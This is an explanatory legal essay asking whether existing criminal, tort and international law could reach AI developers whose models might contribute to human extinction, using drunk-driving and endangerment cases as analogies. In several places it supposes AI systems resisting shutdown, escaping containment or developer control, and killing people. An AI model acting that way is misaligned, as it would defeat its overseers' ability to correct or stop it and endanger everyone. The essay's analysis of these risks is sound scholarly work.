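# Does existing criminal and tort law already reach AI developers whose systems could contribute to human extinction?

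## What would it take for the law to act before a catastrophe?

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills all or nearly all people. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, accept that their technology may add to this risk. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The United States has no general statute against building such systems. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state bans building them. Anyone who wants a court to intervene now has to rely mostly on older criminal and tort law that applies to everyone.

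Most criminal and tort law operates after the event. When a bridge collapses, for example, the families sue, a prosecutor examines the engineer's records, and the next engineer takes more care. An extinction would leave no one to sue, prosecute or judge, so any legal response has to come beforehand and be based on a danger rather than a death.

The law does sometimes act before anyone is harmed. Every US state punishes drunk driving, even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone. Lawyers would spend much of their argument on how closely an AI company's case resembles the drunk driver's.

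### Two routes from AI to extinction

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe through loss of control, in which it acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Anthropic raised the possibility in its filing that models might "resist shutdown". A system could also contribute through misuse, in which it helps a user do something terrible, such as make a biological weapon. How likely either is remains in dispute.

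The law can treat the same damage differently depending on how it came about. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In one, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. In the other, a company releases a model without properly checking how people might abuse it, and a criminal uses it to build the worm. Only the second case has a criminal between the developer and the damage, and a court may not hold that developer liable if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. Developers who have publicly warned of this kind of misuse will find it harder to call it unforeseeable.

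### Why liability afterwards cannot do the job

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes tort law as the only existing legal institution that governs AI development in any general way. Tort law deters mainly through damages, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full.

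In Ramakrishnan's example, an accident would do $200 billion of damage, and the developer, which owns $5 billion, can choose among three levels of safety. Suppose the developer is strictly liable, meaning it pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The prices and odds in the table are Ramakrishnan's. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, with the developer's payout capped at $5 billion.

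| Level of safety | Price | Chance of accident | Price plus expected damage to everyone | Price plus expected payout by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

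The developer does best by buying the basic level and stopping there. Everyone else would want the comprehensive one.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which only a careless developer pays. A developer that bought the comprehensive level could then hope that a jury would clear it, so the extra $190 million buys some protection against ruin. This strengthens the incentive to prevent a $200 billion accident, though Ramakrishnan still concludes that liability after the fact cannot be the main safeguard against harms on this scale. The rule adds no incentive to prevent extinction, because no jury would be left and the expected payout is zero in every row. The developer that spends nothing on safety therefore has the smallest bill. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a motive for care, but that motive does not come from tort law.

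Insurance would not cover liability for human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats literally existential risks as obviously uninsurable on the commercial market and instead considers whether AI companies could pay about $20 billion, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Governments have acted as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear power. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the same role for them in AI, but concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

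The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same problem: most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. If an AI system did modest harm but could have done enormously more, the jury would add a sum for the risk of the larger disaster, so the developer would pay for that risk before the disaster happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that small harms which track the large risk may be hard to find. The scheme also still needs a victim before courts can act. Acting after the first small accident is much better than never acting, but a developer whose first serious accident caused human extinction would never pay.

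### Crimes and torts

Suppose the drunk man does hit somebody. Two separate cases can follow, as CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a legal textbook, explains, with different parties bringing them for different purposes. A public prosecutor can charge him with a crime. The decision belongs to the prosecutor, not the victim, and a conviction can mean prison. The victim can sue him for a tort, usually negligence, and ask for money. She ordinarily has to prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out:

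- he owed her a duty of care;
- he breached it;
- she suffered an injury that courts recognise;
- his breach caused that injury.

A prosecutor can charge a reckless driver who hits nobody, but a woman he nearly hit can't prove two elements of a negligence claim, causation and harm.

Governments, as well as victims, can bring civil suits. The Florida Attorney General, for example, has sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asking a court to stop certain practices in the state and end an alleged public nuisance.

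Criminal and civil cases also have different standards of proof. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The same crash can therefore lead to both an acquittal and a large civil award.

These standards set how strong the evidence of a danger must be, and a danger can be proved even when the harm is unlikely. The prosecutor in the drunk-driving case has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the man was driving while over the alcohol limit. She does not have to prove that he would have crashed, and on any one trip he probably would not have. Likewise, a prosecutor who charged a developer with creating a danger would have to prove that the danger was real and large enough to count, not that AI will kill everyone. A one-in-a-hundred risk could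 in principle meet that test if the evidence for that figure was good.

### The ladder of mental states

Most serious crimes have a mental element, which is what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template that many states have copied in part, ranks the possibilities in four levels.

Purpose is the highest rung, as when a driver sees a rival on the pavement and steers at him. Knowledge is the second, as when he does not aim to kill anyone but takes the quickest way home through a packed street market, practically certain that he will. Recklessness is the third, and it means that he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, he drives knowing that he is drunk and knowing the danger drunk drivers pose. Under the Code, he is still reckless if he misses the risk only because he got himself drunk. Negligence is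 the lowest rung, where he should have been aware of the risk but was not, like a sober driver who never read the drowsiness warning on his new tablets. Proof of a higher rung always satisfies a lower one.

Under the Code, recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from proper behaviour, so an ordinary lapse is not enough. Tort negligence has no such requirement, and a driver can be liable for a moment's carelessness. A developer could therefore be negligent in tort without being criminally negligent.

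Hardly anyone suggests that frontier developers want to kill humanity or are practically certain that they will. The debate over their criminal liability is therefore about recklessness and negligence, and mostly about recklessness, since their own warnings are evidence that they know of the risk.

### Crimes that need no victim

Some crimes are complete only when the harm occurs, and homicide is the clearest example. Under the Model Penal Code's provisions, which Open Casebook reprints, a person commits homicide by causing another's death purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Whatever the mental state, someone must die, so a driver who swerves home without killing anyone has not committed homicide, no matter how drunk he was.

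The law of attempts covers people who try to commit a crime and fail. The driver is guilty of attempted murder if he steers at his rival and misses, but not if he just weaves home, because then he is not trying to kill anyone. Under the Code, recklessly risking a death does not count as attempting to cause it. A developer that hopes its systems will turn out safe is therefore not guilty of attempted murder.

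The remaining option is the endangerment offence, a crime that is complete once the danger exists, even if nobody gets hurt. Drunk driving is a specialised example, and some states also have a general offence of recklessly endangering other people. The specialised offence is far easier to apply because legislators have already set a limit, 0.08 per cent blood alcohol in most states. A court only has to check the test result, and nobody has to prove that the particular driver was dangerous. No such limit exists for AI, so a prosecutor using a general offence would have to persuade a jury that training or releasing a particular model created a substantial risk, that nothing justified it, and that the people in charge knew.

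### Damages and injunctions

A civil court can award damages, which are money for a loss, or grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The distinction matters for dangers that have not yet caused harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court majority gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. That, the majority wrote, is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The case concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to potential creditors could claim damages in federal court for that mistake. The other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company, could not, because a mere risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages.

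The justices still allow a person facing a future harm to seek an injunction to prevent it, so long as the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Suppose a man drives home drunk every Friday and says he means to keep doing it. A woman who lives on his road has no loss for which to claim damages, but she has the beginnings of an argument for an injunction. In practice she rarely needs one, because the state can suspend his licence. Developers need no licence to train a frontier model, so officials have nothing comparable to suspend.

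An injunction can also reach a company's decision to build a system at all, which negligence law mostly leaves alone. Weil points out, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that a plaintiff who sues for negligence must identify some reasonable precaution the company failed to take, and that not building the system does not count as one. In a negligence suit for damages, the court therefore considers how carefully the company built the system. A group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November 2026 to decide whether AI companies may go on building their systems, and Florida had raised the same question against OpenAI two months earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

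### Fifty answers

Criminal and tort law in the United States are mostly state law. Federal crimes and statutes exist too, but there is no single American law of negligence or homicide. Even states that borrowed from the Model Penal Code edited it. The Code compares a reckless person's conduct with what a "law-abiding person" would do, while New Jersey's version, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), uses "reasonable person". That edit may rarely change a verdict, but other differences can decide a case. New York has a general offence of reckless endangerment, but California, where several leading developers are based, does not, so a prosecutor in San Francisco would have to find a narrower crime that fits.

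Tort law varies in the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide over whether a developer must pay when someone else misuses its model, much as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. The same claim on the same facts may therefore succeed in one state and fail in another.

### What a court would have to decide

In any of these states, a case against a developer raises separate questions, and it can succeed on one and fail on another. The case needs a prohibited act, meaning an existing crime or civil wrong that covers training or releasing a model. Legislatures have specifically outlawed drunk driving, but lawyers pursuing a developer would have to rely on statutes and court decisions written with other dangers in mind.

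If the claim has a mental element, the next question is what the people in charge intended, knew or disregarded, and which people count as the company. A negligence plaintiff must have suffered an injury, but a prosecutor can bring an endangerment charge over the danger alone. A prosecutor acts for the state and so does not have to show standing, the personal stake a plaintiff must have before a court will hear the case. Standing could be a serious obstacle for a private person whose only complaint is that she may die along with everyone else.

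A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs on everything else would still have to choose a remedy, and stopping an AI company is more complicated than stopping a drunk driver. The order might forbid all further training, forbid only training above some level of capability, or let the work continue under safeguards that the judge would have to understand well enough to enforce.

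## Is there already a law against destroying humanity?

No treaty in force and no American statute expressly makes it a crime to destroy humanity, or to risk doing so. Several laws come close enough that a prosecutor would consider them first. To see how close, suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the company's next model will escape control and kill everyone. She dreads that outcome, thinks her engineers will probably avoid it, and orders them to start training.

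### Genocide

Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide requires "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such" (quoted in *Reading Lemkin Today*, 2025). The American version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022), requires "specific intent" to destroy all or a substantial part of such a group. It applies in peacetime, covers anyone present in the United States, and punishes attempts and conspiracies as severely as the completed crime. If three people plot to wipe out an ethnic group with a virus, the government can therefore charge them before anyone falls ill.

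The chief executive has no such purpose. Nearly all courts treat the intent to destroy as the individual defendant's state of mind, an approach that Mohan (2025) describes and disputes in *Reframing Genocide*. A court that looked to the company's plans instead would not convict her either, because the company does not plan to kill anybody.

Someone who did want humanity to end would be a harder case under genocide law. A prosecutor could argue that wanting to kill everyone includes wanting to destroy each national and religious group, such as Norwegians and Sikhs. The defence would reply that the words "as such" in the definition of genocide tie the intent to the group's identity, and that someone who kills everybody singles out no group. A prosecutor with good evidence that the defendant wanted to end humanity could avoid this argument by charging attempted murder or conspiracy to murder.

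### Extermination

The victims of extermination, which is a crime against humanity, do not have to belong to any particular group. The International Criminal Court (2021) in The Hague can try the crime under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The court's member states agreed on a list of elements, which Britain copied into the UK Government's *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2004* (2004). A prosecutor has to prove that:

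- the accused killed at least one person, whether directly or by, for example, cutting off food or medicine;
- the killing was a mass killing of civilians, or part of one;
- it formed part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population;
- the accused knew that it was part of such an attack, or intended it to be.

The attack need not be military, but it must follow from the policy of a state or an organisation, which must "actively promote or encourage" it. A large company might count as an organisation, though judges at the court have disagreed about how closely an organisation must resemble a state. The bigger obstacle is that building a product that might kill people does not amount to a policy of killing them.

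The chief executive's state of mind also fails to meet the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge, which applies unless a particular crime has its own rule. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Canadian Bar Association's *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* describes this second kind of intent as foreseeing the result as virtually certain and going ahead anyway, and a one in ten chance is far from virtually certain.

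If the developer were instead sure that the model would kill everyone and built it anyway, she would have the required awareness, but the prosecutor would still have to show an attack "directed against" civilians. Under the treaty, judges may not extend a crime by analogy and must resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. On the text, the defence probably has the stronger argument on this point.

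The treaty also holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes, with a less demanding mental element. A civilian superior is liable if she "consciously disregarded information" clearly indicating that people under her control were committing such crimes, and then failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. A prosecutor would probably struggle to treat an AI agent as a subordinate, because the rule requires the subordinate to have committed a crime and the court has jurisdiction only over human beings. That limit also means it can try the people in a company but not the company itself.

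The United States has not joined the court and has no federal offence of crimes against humanity. The court can still act if the conduct takes place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has made these crimes part of its domestic law, so a prosecutor in London could bring the charge without the court, but would have to prove the same elements.

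David Crane, a former international prosecutor, proposes a new crime against humanity called "mass destruction" in JURIST's *When a State Decides It Can't Win, It Begins to Punish Civilians* (2026). He suggests either amending the Rome Statute or using its existing category of "other inhumane acts". His proposal concerns states that devastate a civilian population in war. A prosecutor might try to use the existing category against an AI developer, but it covers only acts "intentionally causing great suffering" or serious injury, and the prosecutor would still have to prove an attack on a civilian population.

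A separate treaty on crimes against humanity would not change this by itself, because the draft governments are working on takes its definition almost word for word from the Rome Statute. The treaty could be ready as soon as 2029, according to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025).

### Weapons of mass destruction

Section 2332a of Title 18 makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. Prosecutors need not prove an attack on a population or hatred of a group. The definition covers bombs and similar devices, weapons that kill with toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation, but not AI models.

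Two other sections apply before anyone uses a weapon. Section 175 covers a person who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. Section 229 does much the same for chemical weapons. Both also cover equipment, but only if it is specifically designed for the purpose, as a device for spreading a pathogen would be. A general-purpose AI model is designed for many uses, not specifically for use in a weapon.

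Judges are unlikely to stretch the definitions in weapons laws to cover AI. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used section 229, the chemical weapons statute, against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The chemicals fitted the statute's literal definition, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault. A prosecutor who called a language model a biological weapon would have a weaker case, because the model does not fit the literal definition.

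A charge of helping someone else is more promising. Section 175 also covers anyone who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation to obtain a biological weapon, and section 229 covers anyone who helps another person, "in any way", to obtain a chemical one. Section 842(p) makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that they intend to use the instruction for a violent federal crime. An employee who kept a customer's account open, knowing that the customer was planning a gas attack, could face charges under these laws. A company that releases a model, aware only that some unknown customer might one day misuse it, does not have that kind of knowledge.

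These statutes are almost useless against loss of control. If an escaped AI system made a pathogen on its own, a prosecutor would still have to find a person who knowingly took part.

### Ecocide and crimes against the human species

In June 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the campaign group Stop Ecocide proposed a new international crime of ecocide. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh 2021) presents it as a fifth crime for the International Criminal Court, alongside genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Rome Statute expressly protects the environment only in war, and only from damage that is widespread, long-term and severe, and clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

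The panel's definition of ecocide covers unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Unlike extermination, ecocide requires the defendant to know only that the damage is substantially likely, not virtually certain, and the crime is complete when she acts, even if the damage never occurs.

The chief executive would be at more risk under this law than under any of the others, but she would have defences. She could argue that one in ten is not a substantial likelihood. If her conduct was otherwise lawful, the prosecutor would have to show that it was wanton, meaning that she recklessly disregarded damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. She would then present evidence of benefits such as cancer drugs. The law also requires damage to the environment,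 and an AI system that killed everyone with a virus might leave forests healthier than before. The prosecutor could reply that the definition includes the biosphere and that people are part of it.

The court's member states have not adopted the proposal. Even if they did, the court could not prosecute the companies themselves unless governments also changed the Rome Statute to cover them, as a contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* points out.

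Belgium's parliament put ecocide into a new criminal code in 2024, with a prison term of up to 20 years, but defined the offence narrowly. It requires a deliberate, unlawful act that causes serious, widespread and long-term damage, and the person must know that the act will cause it. For acts inside Belgium, the conduct must also break a federal law or a treaty that binds the federal government. The offence therefore doesn't cover a training run that has not yet caused any harm.

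The French penal code has a part headed "crimes against the human species". Its two main offences, which date in their current form from a 2004 bioethics law, are eugenic practices aimed at organising the selection of people and procedures intended to produce a child genetically identical to another person. Each carries 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. Neither concerns AI, and French judges may not extend a criminal statute by analogy.

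The cloning offence is still a useful model because the legislature banned a particular technique by name. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the clone or the species suffered, or even that a child was born.

### Two proposed crimes

Proponents of a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, argue that it is not just an extreme case of genocide or crimes against humanity. The tests above support this view. Genocide law protects only particular kinds of group, and humanity is not one of them. Extermination requires an organised attack, but a biologist acting alone could cause human extinction. Proponents call for a dedicated treaty urgently because technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses could soon enable many governments and private groups to cause extinction.

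The proposed crime requires intent, so it would apply to a doomsday cult but not to the chief executive of an AI company that caused human extinction by accident. Covering her would require an offence closer to manslaughter, which can be committed without intending to kill.

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime called "postericide": intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The conduct must create or worsen an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out the species if it continued. As with drunk driving, the conduct can be criminal even if it harms nobody. McKinnon acknowledges that this crime would be new. Domestic law has many crimes of endangerment, but international criminal law has none, and McKinnon describes all its offences as requiring intention.

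The philosopher Larry May argues that violence harms humanity as a whole, and so can be a crime against humanity, only when the attacker chooses victims because they belong to a smaller group. This has the odd result that endangering everyone is not a crime against humanity. McKinnon rejects the condition, arguing that the law exists to protect basic rights and that near extinction would destroy the security on which everyone's rights depend.

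AI developers could find a good reply in McKinnon's own paper. McKinnon would ignore the exact odds of a catastrophe only where people understand well how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up. Her main example is climate change. The paper groups AI with nanotechnology and particle collider accidents, as dangers backed by far less evidence or reliable theory. A prosecutor today could draw on nine more years of AI research, but she would still have to explain to a court how the catastrophe would happen.

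McKinnon also concedes that a law of postericide might backfire, because people who feared prosecution could try very hard to hide what they were doing.

### No crime without a law

If Congress passed an omnicide statute next year, it could not apply to anything a developer did this year, because the Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to punish people under criminal laws passed after they acted. The Supreme Court also held in 1812 that federal judges have no power to create crimes. The Rome Statute includes the same principle, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law").

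In *Holly's basilisk*, the campaigner Holly Elmore expects AI developers to argue that they broke no existing law, and does not find this defense persuasive. Elmore imagines an AI disaster that kills many people but leaves the world able to respond, followed by "the Berkeley trials, perhaps". Elmore points out that the defendants at Nuremberg made the same argument and that the tribunal convicted most of them anyway.

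Britain, France and Russia used the phrase "crimes against humanity" in a joint statement on the massacres of Armenians during the First World War, but the concept entered law only in 1945, at Nuremberg, according to Global Challenges' *Genocide, the War of Words*. Genocide was not yet an international crime. On the charge of waging aggressive war, the judges reasoned that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it is not unjust to punish a man who attacks his neighbours in breach of treaties, because he must know he is doing wrong.

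The comparison with Nuremberg is weaker than it looks, because the tribunal was mostly giving new names to acts that everyone knew were forbidden. Germany had signed a treaty renouncing war in 1928, and murdering civilians was already a crime in every country involved. No treaty forbids training a large AI model, and the governments that might one day prosecute the developers are among their customers.

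The trials Elmore describes, like those at Nuremberg, would come after the killing. By then prosecutors would hardly need a precedent for retroactive law, because recklessly causing death is already a crime. Elmore predicts that the companies' record will look like "an obvious pattern of reckless endangerment", and some states can already punish reckless endangerment before any disaster.

### What governments owe

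International law may already require governments to act, even though it does not punish the developers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) argue that the right to life obliges every state to regulate AI because of the extinction risk. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, and in the European and American human rights conventions.

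The right to life forbids a state from taking life arbitrarily and requires it to protect people from threats that come from elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to mudslides, so the threat does not have to be caused by a person. That matters for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Under the same duty, a state may also have to answer for harm abroad that starts on its own territory.

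Human rights bodies have used different tests for how much proof of danger the duty requires. In a 1998 case about a known individual at risk from a criminal, the European court asked whether the police knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". A sceptical government would insist on that test, since experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have also endorsed precaution, the principle that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction over grave and irreversible harm.

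But both bodies were discussing the environment. The extension to AI is an argument by analogy that reasonable lawyers could reject. Some read the precautionary principle as allowing but not requiring states to regulate uncertain dangers. Critics also say that regulation would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to a speculative fear. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

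If they are right, a state must act. European decisions on dangerous activities require states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, and to make practical safety measures compulsory for everyone involved. States may choose the means, but their rules must effectively deter threats to life. Those rules could include the criminal offence that is now missing.

None of this binds the chief executive. Human rights treaties are promises by states, and they arose to protect citizens from their own governments. The right to life would directly bind a government laboratory that built a frontier model, but it does not directly bind OpenAI. The United Nations Guiding Principles call on businesses to respect human rights, but they have no legal force. Druzin and colleagues think international law might one day place duties on companies, although they accept that it does not yet do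 so. For now, the duty can bind a private developer only through laws that its government chooses to pass.

It is also hard to enforce against the United States, which disputes that the Covenant protects people outside its territory and has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. Another state could complain, but the committee can only make recommendations. American courts cannot enforce the treaty's rights without further legislation, because the Senate approved it on that understanding.

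## Can creating a risk be a crime when nobody has been hurt?

Many American states already punish people for creating a danger, even if nobody is hurt and no treaty applies. The wording often comes from the Model Penal Code. Section 211.2 covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Section 220.2 covers dangers to many people at once, and applies to anyone who recklessly risks a catastrophe by using "fire, explosives or other dangerous means". The list of dangerous means includes floods, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage".

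Pennsylvania copied both sections closely. New Jersey and New York use wording of their own.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, section 2705 | Recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury | 2 years |
| Pennsylvania, section 3302(b) | Recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or another dangerous means | 7 years |
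| New Jersey, section 2C:17-2(c) | Recklessly create a risk of widespread injury or damage | 18 months |
| New York, section 120.20 | Recklessly create a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person | 364 days |
| New York, section 120.25 | Recklessly create a grave risk of death, with depraved indifference to human life | 7 years |

New Jersey's offence would be the easiest to apply to AI, because its legislators dropped the Model Penal Code's reference to dangerous means. The New Jersey Code's *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2009) covers a person who causes such harm "in any manner", and its clause on risk doesn't specify any means.

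Few states make it a crime to risk a catastrophe as well as to cause one. Pennsylvania, New Jersey and four others do, according to The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute*. Maine's catastrophe offence, in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, applies only after a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures ten people. The cause must be fire, flood, a virus or some similar force or substance that is "dangerous to human life and difficult to confine". The quoted words would describe an escaped AI system fairly well, but software is hardly a force or a substance.

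New York's felony of reckless endangerment is hard to prove because it requires "depraved indifference" to human life. In 2006 the state's highest court reduced a man's conviction to a misdemeanour after he had tried to kill himself by sealing his apartment and turning on the gas. A spark from his refrigerator set off an explosion that wrecked neighbouring apartments but seriously injured nobody. The court reduced the conviction because the trial judge had found him reckless but not depravedly indifferent. A chief executive who dreads a disaster and spends heavily on preventing one would also argue that they were not depravedly indifferent.

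### Federal law and California

Congress has never passed a general endangerment offence, and its endangerment crimes apply only to particular activities. For example, a person who breaks the hazardous waste laws, knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, can go to prison for up to 15 years.

California has no general offence either, and a prosecutor there would probably start with criminal public nuisance. The Penal Code's definition of a public nuisance includes anything "injurious to health" that interferes with a considerable number of people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The maximum sentence is six months in jail. If a district attorney or city attorney gives a property owner written notice to end a nuisance there, each day it continues after that is a separate offence. Officials can also bring civil nuisance suits, which have a lower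 standard of proof.

The word "injurious" is an obstacle for the prosecutor, because a training run that might one day lead to a disaster has not yet harmed anyone, unlike a factory whose fumes make the neighbours ill. The prosecutor could reply that American judges have long treated storing explosives near homes as a nuisance, even before anything blows up.

Another California law, the Corporate Criminal Liability Act, requires managers who know of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn their employees. Failing to do so is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt. But the danger must create a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and it must fall under some agency's regulatory authority. A developer could also argue that a danger it has described publicly isn't concealed, though that argument might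 not cover dangers revealed only in unpublished test results.

### Loaded and unloaded guns

A prosecutor with a suitable statute still has to prove that the danger was real. In 1976, Mary Trowbridge argued with two police officers and then pointed a BB gun at them. The officers took cover and drew their own weapons. A jury convicted her of recklessly endangering them, but the Superior Court of Pennsylvania overturned the conviction in *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978) because the gun was unloaded.

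The judges reasoned that the offence requires danger, "not merely the apprehension of danger", so the prosecution had to show that Trowbridge had the "actual present ability to inflict harm". They also noted that Pennsylvania's legislators had left out one sentence when they copied a section of the Model Penal Code. That sentence presumes danger whenever someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not he believes it is loaded.

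Pointing an empty gun at someone can still be dangerous. The judges gave the example of pointing one at the driver of a full car going fifty miles an hour, who might panic and crash. A loaded gun doesn't have to fire for there to be endangerment. In an earlier case, the defendant pulled the trigger and the one live cartridge misfired, and the court found enough evidence of endangerment.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, has said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In Pennsylvania, the defence would reply that nobody has shown the gun is loaded. The prosecutor would need evidence of what a particular model can do, such as a developer's own test results showing that it can break out of a secure environment or help someone make a dangerous virus.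 Public fear of AI would not be enough, however widespread or reasonable it was.

Creating a risk can be a crime, though, even if the chance of harm is small and nobody is the target. Judge Murray (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Scott Murray*, reviews a series of cases about gunshots that hit no one. A man who fired once into a wooded hillside behind his home, away from other people, was not guilty of endangerment. A woman who fired a warning shot into the air outside her home in Philadelphia was guilty, because a stray bullet is far more dangerous in a crowded city. She aimed at nobody and probably would have hit nobody, but her shot created a small chance of death spread over everyone nearby. A prosecutor would describe extinction risk the same way.

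The defendant in the 2025 case said his handgun went off by accident when he picked it up from his bed. The bullet went through the wall into his neighbour's kitchen. The danger was real, but the court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he recognised the risk and chose to go ahead anyway.

Even the drunk driver might not be guilty of the general offence. A Pennsylvania court held in 1998 that driving drunk is not reckless endangerment by itself, and that the prosecution must also show unsafe driving that creates a substantial risk of injury. He would still be guilty under the specific law against drunk driving.

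None of the state offences in the table requires the harm to be imminent. In Pennsylvania, the defendant's ability to cause harm must be "present", but the harm itself could come later. In another Pennsylvania case, the defendants poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the state's Supreme Court upheld their convictions for risking a catastrophe because the offence required only that they create a risk of widespread injury. It did not matter that the government had contained much of the pollution. An AI developer therefore could not rely on the possibility that someone else would prevent the disaster.

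### Is software a "dangerous means"?

Pennsylvania's catastrophe offence has been applied to an ordinary business. Part of a pier in Philadelphia collapsed in 1994. Over the following years, the men who ran a nightclub on the pier patched it up but repeatedly declined to pay for full repairs. On 18 May 2000 an expert told them that the pier would collapse that evening. They opened the club anyway, and the pier collapsed, dropping forty-six people into the river and killing three of them.

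Prosecutors charged the men with risking a catastrophe, among other crimes. The trial court dismissed that charge because running a nightclub was not the right type of act, and an appeal court agreed in *Commonwealth v. Karetny*. Judge Stevens dissented, arguing that the statute's list of dangerous means is not exhaustive. He borrowed an example from the hazardous waste case: a school bus driver who deliberately speeds through a red light with a full bus is guilty of risking a catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. In 2005 Justice Castille, writing for the state's Supreme Court, reinstated the charge and sent the case for trial, holding that the means need not involve an inherently dangerous act.

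A prosecutor would argue that if a nightclub can be a dangerous means, so can an AI system. The statute's wording gives her another argument. The current text, which FindLaw (2025) reprints, says that "any other means" includes selling or providing permits to transport hazardous materials in violation of the state's transport rules. A permit is dangerous only because of what somebody does with it, so the legislature did not limit the offence to physical forces, and software that could lead to widespread deaths might qualify.

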